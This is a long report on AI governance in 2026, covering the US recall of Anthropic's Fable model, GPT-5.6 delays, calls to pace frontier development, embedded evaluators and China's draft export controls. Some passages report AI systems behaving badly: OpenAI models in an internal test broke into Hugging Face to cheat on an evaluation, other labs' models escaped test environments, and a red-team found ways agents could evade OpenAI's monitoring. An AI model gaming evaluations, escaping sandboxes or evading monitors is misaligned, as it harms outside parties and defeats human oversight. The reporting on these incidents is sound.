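Sacks said that the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". But in Anthropic's tests, three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Fable had found for Amazon's researchers. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws.

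Anthropic was judging its own product, but it had some outside support. It showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions a normal defender would ask, and that the government's response did not match what the report contained. The cybersecurity experts' open letter also pointed out that other leading models had the same problem. Officials say the government ran its own tests, but they have not released the results.

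Showing that weaker models could do the same does not fully answer the government's worry. Someone who gets completely past Fable's filters has access to Mythos, which Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for the public, while someone who gets past GPT-5.5's filters has only a weaker model. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they fell short of the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, a small hole in Fable's safeguards mattered because it suggested there might be larger ones, even if no one had yet obtained anything dangerous through it.

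Anthropic says Amazon's technique got past the block on mostly harmless requests, which Fable refuses as a precaution, but not the block on dangerous ones. By the time Fable returned, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a whole class of dangerous behaviour, though Anthropic had said at launch that it expected somebody eventually would. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why those safeguards justified recalling Fable within a day of Jassy's call.

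The jailbreak is also a poor explanation for the order's scope. The order covered Mythos 5, which only vetted users could access, including some who were defending important American systems. A rule based on nationality also would not stop an American criminal from using a jailbreak.

Suspicions about China fit the details of the controls better. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. That suspicion would explain why the controls included Mythos 5 and focused on foreigners, and perhaps why officials chose a provision about military intelligence. But Anthropic says that officials never raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls, and there is no public evidence of it beyond the dispute over the telecommunications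 company.

Some people suspected revenge for the Pentagon dispute, and Hegseth encouraged them by writing that events had proved him right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. Sacks denied any connection. The evidence of retaliation is weaker than it was in March, because the government gave Anthropic a way back within three weeks and soon restrained OpenAI too, though it had no similar dispute with that company. Based on public information, the government had grounds to ask for a quick fix and closer monitoring, but it has not shown why hundreds of millions of users had to lose Fable on a few hours' notice.

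### GPT-5.6 and the split among Trump's allies

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was ready while Anthropic was still negotiating, and the White House asked OpenAI to delay a broad release. On 26 June the company confirmed that the model would go first to a limited group of organisations vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI complained that such reviews were not sustainable, but it complied, and released GPT-5.6 generally on 9 July. Later that month Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

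The request to OpenAI divided people who had welcomed Trump's hands-off policy. Sacks had defended the controls on Anthropic as a reluctant last resort, but two weeks later he wrote that Trump had been right to make American AI policy "pro-innovation", and that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* describes a split over whether security concerns outweigh keeping American companies ahead of China. Bessent, Lutnick and the NSA had acted on the security side.

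The objection about China has some force. Two security evaluations cited by Axios found that Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models in cybersecurity. Anthropic says nothing matches Mythos 5, and both claims can be true only if the evaluations left that model out. But even if Chinese models are only close, holding back an American model for weeks keeps it from law-abiding defenders while attackers can use a Chinese one that is nearly as good. The delays were short, though. GPT-5.6 reached the public about two weeks after OpenAI announced the restriction, and no Chinese developer is known to have overtaken OpenAI in the meantime.

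Free-market groups objected to the method. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* noted that all software has flaws and asked whether the government now had a kill switch it could use whenever somebody reported one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the June order had in effect created an involuntary preapproval system, and that what happened to Fable and GPT-5.6 confirmed this.

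Investors were troubled most by the uncertainty. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the interventions "hugely bearish". Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supported clear regulation but that it was hard to build for a moving target. Anthropic also supported regulation. In a policy essay published two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified outsiders, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted the government to be able to block a model that failed. Anthropic repeated in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should have this power, under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

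### The August framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not say what was in it. Forlini reported the next day that the White House had no plans to publish the text. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they had not seen the details of the finished version before the White House briefed companies on 4 August. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies also attended the briefing. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that those present agreed to the arrangement.

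The public does not know which models the framework covers, who the trusted partners are, or how the government will protect what it learns. The order classified the benchmark and its threshold, but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country could not regulate its most important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner also asks whether a developer that takes part may still share its models with foreign governments, as Anthropic did when Britain's institute tested Fable.

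Secrecy makes sense for the benchmark, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just under the threshold, and a description of the most dangerous skills would interest attackers. Neither reason applies to the review procedure. While it is secret, a small company that was not at the briefing cannot tell whether its next model is covered, how long a review takes or what it would be agreeing to.

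### How voluntary the review is

A developer can legally decline to cooperate. The June order has no penalties, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists refusal by a major developer among the gaps in the scheme. But officials have talked as though declining were unacceptable. One told Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. Others complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order, though it asked only for voluntary cooperation and its framework did not yet exist. When a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next company come forward, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

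*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, therefore calls the framework voluntary in name only, as do the free-market critics. The record supports this view for the largest closed developers. Commerce's legal theory may be weak, but a company would have to keep its model offline while it proved that in court. Anthropic, valued at $965 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public, would struggle to go months without its best product. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 on request, without any publicly known letter.

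The licensing that Anderljung and colleagues discussed in 2023 would have included published safety standards and a regulator answerable for its decisions. The 2026 arrangement lets the government stop a model without either. It also doesn't give developers the main benefit of a licence, which is being able to rely on it. Anthropic had let government testers attack Fable's safeguards, told officials when it would release the model and, by its own account, obtained their approval. The government still stopped the model three days after its launch, and in his letter of 26 June Lutnick reserved the right to tighten the requirements again.

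Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks release is the wrong moment for the main check. Companies want to launch fast, so there will be pressure to finish any pre-launch test quickly. A model can also do harm before its release, if employees misuse it or somebody steals it. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, she proposed assessing the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps quarterly, whether or not a launch was due. This would need an agency with enough technical staff and a legal right to enter, and the June order provides neither.

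The threat of a recall also works only on closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic jointly urged the administration to cover all highly capable models, open or closed, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. That would subject their American competitors to the same review, but a Chinese developer that publishes its weights has no reason to volunteer for it.

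## July to December 2026: AI companies call for a slower pace

In July 2026 the government was still writing a procedure for reviewing models shortly before their release. Such a review would probably not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, because the models escaped during an internal test.

One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol and another was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The test required the models to find and exploit software flaws. They broke into Hugging Face to find the solutions instead of working through the problems. Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026) describes this as cheating on an evaluation. Nobody had told the models to attack another company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as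 momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported at least two outside companies as victims.

Helen Toner was among those who pressed OpenAI for a fuller account, so that others could learn from the incident "rather than blowing past it" (Forlini, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). In late August it emerged that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the breach (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI said it was tightening the security of its research systems, monitoring its models' written reasoning and centralising its response to incidents.

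The damage was small, but the incident changed the debate by giving people who wanted AI companies to slow down an example from a leading developer's own test environment. Until then, they had mostly argued from forecasts. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also escaped test environments that summer, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

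### From a letter to a common call

Anthropic had already called in June for a mechanism to coordinate a worldwide pause in AI development. It disclosed then that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. They might all be safer if they slowed down together, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others.

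On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), more than 1,200 on the second (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026).

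The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and signing committed no company to anything. OpenAI endorsed the letter, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary on the text, that preparation should start early because slowing down takes cooperation between companies and eventually between governments. He expects that if nobody has prepared, they will either fail to cooperate or have to use much worse methods.

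On Saturday 12 September, Amodei dropped his earlier condition and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' abilities. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of models that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

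In 2023, Amodei had seen little sense in a pause, because models were too weak to show the faults that safety researchers needed to study. He now thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. By "pacing" he meant that companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had, without a halt to training. He proposed placing these evaluators inside every frontier company, agreeing on common limits among companies in democratic countries, and seeking an understanding with authoritarian governments. Of these measures, Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators.

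By that evening, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported the call. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed slowing down.

Public support for a slower pace did not solve the prisoner's dilemma. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need the government's help. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law unless the president approves a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act.

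### The Security Council and the White House

On 23 September Amodei and Altman took their case to the UN Security Council, at a meeting that France convened. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman said (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Amodei asked countries to agree that nobody should let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify which models could build them, and to set common standards for testing. Both men also warned against concentrating the power of AI in one company or country. Yoshua Bengio went further and asked for licensing of frontier AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

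Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the executives that the world could not leave this to them. He promised to make control of AI central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. But President Trump objected to this kind of regulation, according to *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks* (Swartz, 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the council that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" AI development or to constrain it with new global institutions.

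The administration did accept a voluntary version of one proposal. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Three months earlier, the administration had taken Anthropic's best models offline within hours over a single jailbreak. Since it had been willing to stop particular models, its objection in September was to standing rules and international bodies.

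### What Anthropic and OpenAI have undertaken

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. The passage reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, gives a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, or how reliably it does what people intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

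Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve the abilities of later models. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese account of the announcements, Amodei argues that even this short wait prevents the fastest feedback loop, in which a new model starts work on its successor as soon as it is ready. He wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

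The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated what these measures would achieve. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives these median figures.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
| A 14-day wait, kept up as AI takes over AI research | About 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research, and about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
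| A 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027, for every improved model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively |

The six-week delay gains only a few days because Anthropic is postponing one training run while the rest of its research continues. The estimates come from a model with wide margins of error, and Lifland thinks it somewhat understates the effect of the training delay. But even if the true figure were five times higher, the delay would gain about two weeks.

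Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is considering what Anthropic loses relative to its competitors, whereas Lifland is considering the time everyone else gains, so both may be right. Investors did not seem to fear a heavy loss. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's newly listed shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened that day.

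Other steps may matter more than the delay. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. These measures reduce the company's revenue or slow its research, though outsiders cannot easily tell by how much.

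*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Hours after Amodei's announcement in November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published two principles for the industry. The first would set limits, adjustable over time, on how much smarter than people AI may become. The second would require developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each new threshold of ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these principles as a starting point for shared standards.

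The education researcher Stephen Downes thought limits that "evolve" amounted to no limits at all (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*). That is harsh, because a threshold that forces a developer to prove something would be a real constraint. But evolving limits constrain nobody until someone fixes a number and decides who may change it. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which would at least give companies a common scale.

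### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access to its internal systems similar to that of its own employees. The six METR staff members have company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive details. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

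METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how much the right to redact can matter. METR had studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the process that Amodei wants to slow. For this assessment Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and according to the report it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers move faster, which is a sensible reason, and such redactions may be unavoidable on this subject. METR was free to give its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust.

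In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Over three weeks, two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports several ways in which an agent could avoid the monitoring. When the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was not legally required to change this, but it has since said that it monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

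An evaluator also depends on employees who speak freely. Whether OpenAI's employees can do so came into doubt on 9 October, when the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

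Both accounts could be true, since a researcher could break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. The public has not seen the messages that would show whether this happened. The effect on colleagues does not depend on who is right. The three wrote that they feared the company's handling of the matter had discouraged open disagreement about safety. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers to the authorities or to managers, but a private evaluator is neither.

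### The case against the companies

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan for legislation "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that the industry was shaping rules to suit itself. InfoQ found a similar suspicion among social media users, one of whom wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to compete with Google, open models or China before becoming a federally protected monopoly.

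The suspicion is reasonable, because a leading company gains if the law slows everyone, and it can pay for evaluators that a newcomer could not afford. But Amodei also wants the government to be able to block models, including Anthropic's own. A company might make the same proposal out of worry or self-interest, so what it gives up before any law requires it is better evidence of its motives, and Anthropic's record on that is mixed.

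Anthropic promised in its first safety policy, published in 2023, to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety, which had supported California's SB 1047, cited that decision when it organised a statement on 18 November calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. Some were safety researchers and others want AI to develop faster, so they are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

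The next day more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety concerns, spoke to them.

Amodei argues that a careful company at the front makes others more careful, because competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) responds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that making rivals both faster and somewhat more careful is a bad strategy if Anthropic's standards are still far too low. Embedded evaluators spread from Anthropic to OpenAI within about a month, which is some evidence for Amodei's argument, although the White House accord was pushing companies in the same direction. Neither Amodei nor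 his critics can show how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic.

Lifland objects to the scale of the plan. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate that agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

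### Whether an outsider can enforce the promises

Anthropic's chief executive announced the company's training delay and 14-day wait in an essay, which describes them as first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". If Anthropic broke either commitment, outsiders could not sue for breach of contract. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic was supposed to pause if its safeguards fell behind, but now management decides each time whether to wait and for how long.

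California's SB 53 comes closest to offering a remedy, since it lets the state penalise a large developer that breaks its published safety plan or misdescribes its precautions. If Anthropic put the 14-day wait into its plan, using a new model too early could be a violation. As long as the promise appears only in an essay, the state would have to show that the company had misled people about it. Anthropic could also lawfully change the plan, just as it needed nobody's permission to drop its commitment to pause.

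METR's staff are well placed to notice a breach because they can see inside the company. But the 14-day promise leaves Anthropic room for interpretation. Someone has to decide whether a model "advances the frontier" and whether an experiment is meant to improve later models' abilities, when the same experiment may also make them safer. The training delay is even harder for the public to check, because nobody outside the company knows when the run would otherwise have begun.

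Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. In Gyges's view, METR has too few people, and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers and banks cannot remove them.

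Despite these ties, METR in October called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", though its best guess was that the risk was indeed low. OpenAI's changes to its monitoring suggest that METR can sometimes embarrass a company into acting, but it cannot stop a training run, fine anyone or insist on staying. Amodei has proposed making both the evaluators and a longer waiting period compulsory, which would require an act of Congress.

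## 2026: China, Europe and countries without frontier laboratories

An act of Congress would not bind developers in Beijing or Hangzhou, including some of the American companies' closest rivals. It also would not give a say to the many countries that have no frontier developer and rely on American or Chinese models. China's government already has a great deal of power over its own AI companies, although most are private.

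### How Beijing directs companies it does not own

The best-known instrument is registration. Since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service is open to the Chinese public and could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Under guidance from 2024, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of test questions it should not answer.

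The main concern behind these rules was information. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) names the rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI as China's most concrete and influential. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that the first two grew out of the Communist Party's long-standing worries about online content. Mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies then shaped the details. The companies therefore have some influence over the rules, though they can't refuse them.

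Registration covers services for the Chinese public but does not stop a company from training a model or publishing its weights for the rest of the world. Data laws apply more broadly, because they rank data by its importance to the state and require an official assessment before some of it leaves the country. Ethics rules issued in April 2026 by the industry ministry and nine other agencies require companies to review their own AI research under official supervision, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. Zhao's *China's new AI rules* describes further rules, from July, on AI agents and on AI that imitates people. China still has no general AI law. The legislature put one on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

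The state also influences who gets computing power. Local governments subsidise it for companies they favour, and in September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop ordering a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Party rules call for a cell in any company with at least three Party members, and state funds hold 1 percent "golden shares" in subsidiaries of Alibaba and of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. These channels of influence leave little public record, so outsiders cannot tell how often officials use them to influence a particular model.

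The Manus case is much better documented. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong 荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, describes what followed. Within two weeks several ministries had opened an investigation. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment prohibited the deal and told the parties to undo it. In August Manus announced that its arrangement with Meta was over and that it was operating as an independent company again. A research institute at Fudan University called the company's approach "going abroad by taking a bath", meaning that it had tried to wash off its Chinese origins. Beijing had the sale undone even though it owned no controlling stake in Manus and the company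 had already left China.

With these powers, Beijing would gain little from taking over its AI companies and would probably lose something. Private companies compete hard on price and quality, which has won them users abroad. Foreign customers and investors would be warier of a state laboratory, and Washington would find it easier to justify sanctions against one. The government also wants the companies to expand. In a five-year plan published on 21 August, the internet regulator promised to help them grow and compete overseas but warned them about bad behaviour there, according to Trivium China. Officials might think differently if they came to see one company's model as a weapon, and their next set of rules treats some AI much like one.

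### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that are banned from export or need an export licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters. The others are in biomedicine and solar power.

Beijing would ban some AI exports completely. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists models trained on the most sensitive national data, and agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The ban also covers technology that uses AI to write malicious code and keep altering it. Other exports would need a licence, including AI tools that help people find software flaws. According to Rong, a large model's core technology would need one if it met any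 of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters, which are roughly the same thing as weights
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world

Biden's 2023 order used the same compute figure. The ranking test avoids the main weakness of a fixed threshold because it adjusts as the technology advances. But a developer training a model cannot know where it will rank, and a model can drop out of the top ten when someone else releases a better one.

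The draft covers transfers of technology out of China. The commerce ministry said that putting a restricted model on servers abroad would count as a transfer, but letting foreigners use it through a website, app or software connection would not. The US government took the opposite view in June by treating ordinary online use of Anthropic's models as an export. China's position is closer to the traditional idea of an export. It is also convenient, because Chinese developers can keep selling to foreign users while the technology stays in China.

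Technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt. Among Rong's examples, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion parameters, but only ERNIE would be fully covered, because the other two are not closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the top ten, but the controls would hardly affect it because DeepSeek has published the weights under a very permissive licence.

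The exemption, however, covers only models already published. A company that wants to publish a new restricted model would need a licence. The ministry promises to grant it automatically, so the company could publish almost as soon as it applied. But once every such release needs government approval, officials can delay or refuse one without a new law.

Some of this has already begun. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control, as in Meta's purchase of Manus. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports, citing an account linked to state television, that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another developer, had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November.

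It is hard to say how far Beijing will go. In July, Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Companies warned regulators that tight controls would slow innovation and lose them users abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. The same month, the heads of Chinese laboratories told the Asia Society that they were under no pressure to close their models, but its *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* suggests that support for open models may be less durable than they believe. The October draft is less strict than the July reports suggested, perhaps partly because of the companies' objections. The ministry's spokesperson said that officials had consulted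 the main companies before publishing it.

### Kimi K3 and the accusation of copying

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the 27th. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot said it was the first open model of that size. A week later, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American CAISI published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the assessment.

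| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Running any code of the attacker's choice, in 41 tasks based on recent browser flaws | 0 tasks | About 20 on average |
| Steps completed in a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete break-ins in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get weaker results from them than these figures show. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack. The gap is still wide, but anyone with enough computing power can now download and run a model that sometimes breaks into a weakly defended network by itself.

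The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from the answers of a stronger model, which TechRadar identified as Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "open source is not open season on American IP". In a response on 27 July, China's commerce ministry rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the ministry made both claims.

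Fable had been publicly available for only about 18 days before Kimi K3 appeared, three in June and the rest in the first half of July. In that time, Moonshot could have collected many of Fable's answers and used them to refine its model. It could hardly have built all of Kimi K3 from them, because the first stage of training a model this large takes much longer. Earlier Claude models had been available for longer, so copying from them would be more plausible.

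Better evidence that distillation matters came in November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, says Z.AI had missed the planned release date of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. An unnamed person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to American companies becoming better at preventing distillation. If that is right, the Chinese ministry's flat denial was wrong about at least one company. It also suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic can partly protect their models by their own technical means.

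A US rule that took effect on 19 November may slow Chinese developers more. It requires licences meant to restrict their use of large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centres outside China. These data centres had let them use Nvidia's processors without importing them. According to the same report, Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses that access entirely. Z.AI has released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that it says performs like one three or four times as large. The US government can still control Chinese AI best through chips, though efficient model designs make up for some of the lost computing power.

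Even if the United States proved its case against Moonshot, it could punish the company but not take back Kimi K3. In a separate matter, it imposed sanctions in October over stolen trade secrets on five Chinese companies linked to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted of theft, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026).

### The dispute over open weights

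A few days after the release of Kimi K3, news outlets reported that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models. On 24 July a group of American companies responded with an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Twenty-five companies signed it at first, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft organised the letter and that 235 companies and organisations had signed by 2 August, including Amazon and the Linux Foundation.

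According to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, the letter does not mention China directly. It argues that open models increase competition and let customers own what they build. It adds that closed models are not automatically safe, since they too can fail or fall into the wrong hands. The text on Microsoft's website accepts that unlawful copying of closed models is a legitimate worry, but asks the government to address this through targeted legal and commercial measures rather than restrict techniques that much of the industry uses.

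Many signatories have a commercial interest in this. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, open or closed, and cloud companies rent out the machines. OpenAI and Google, which mostly sell closed models, signed a day later. Anthropic was the only major AI company that did not sign, and it published its own statement the following Monday. It had asked the administration to review open and closed models alike, so its position is not simply hostile to open models.

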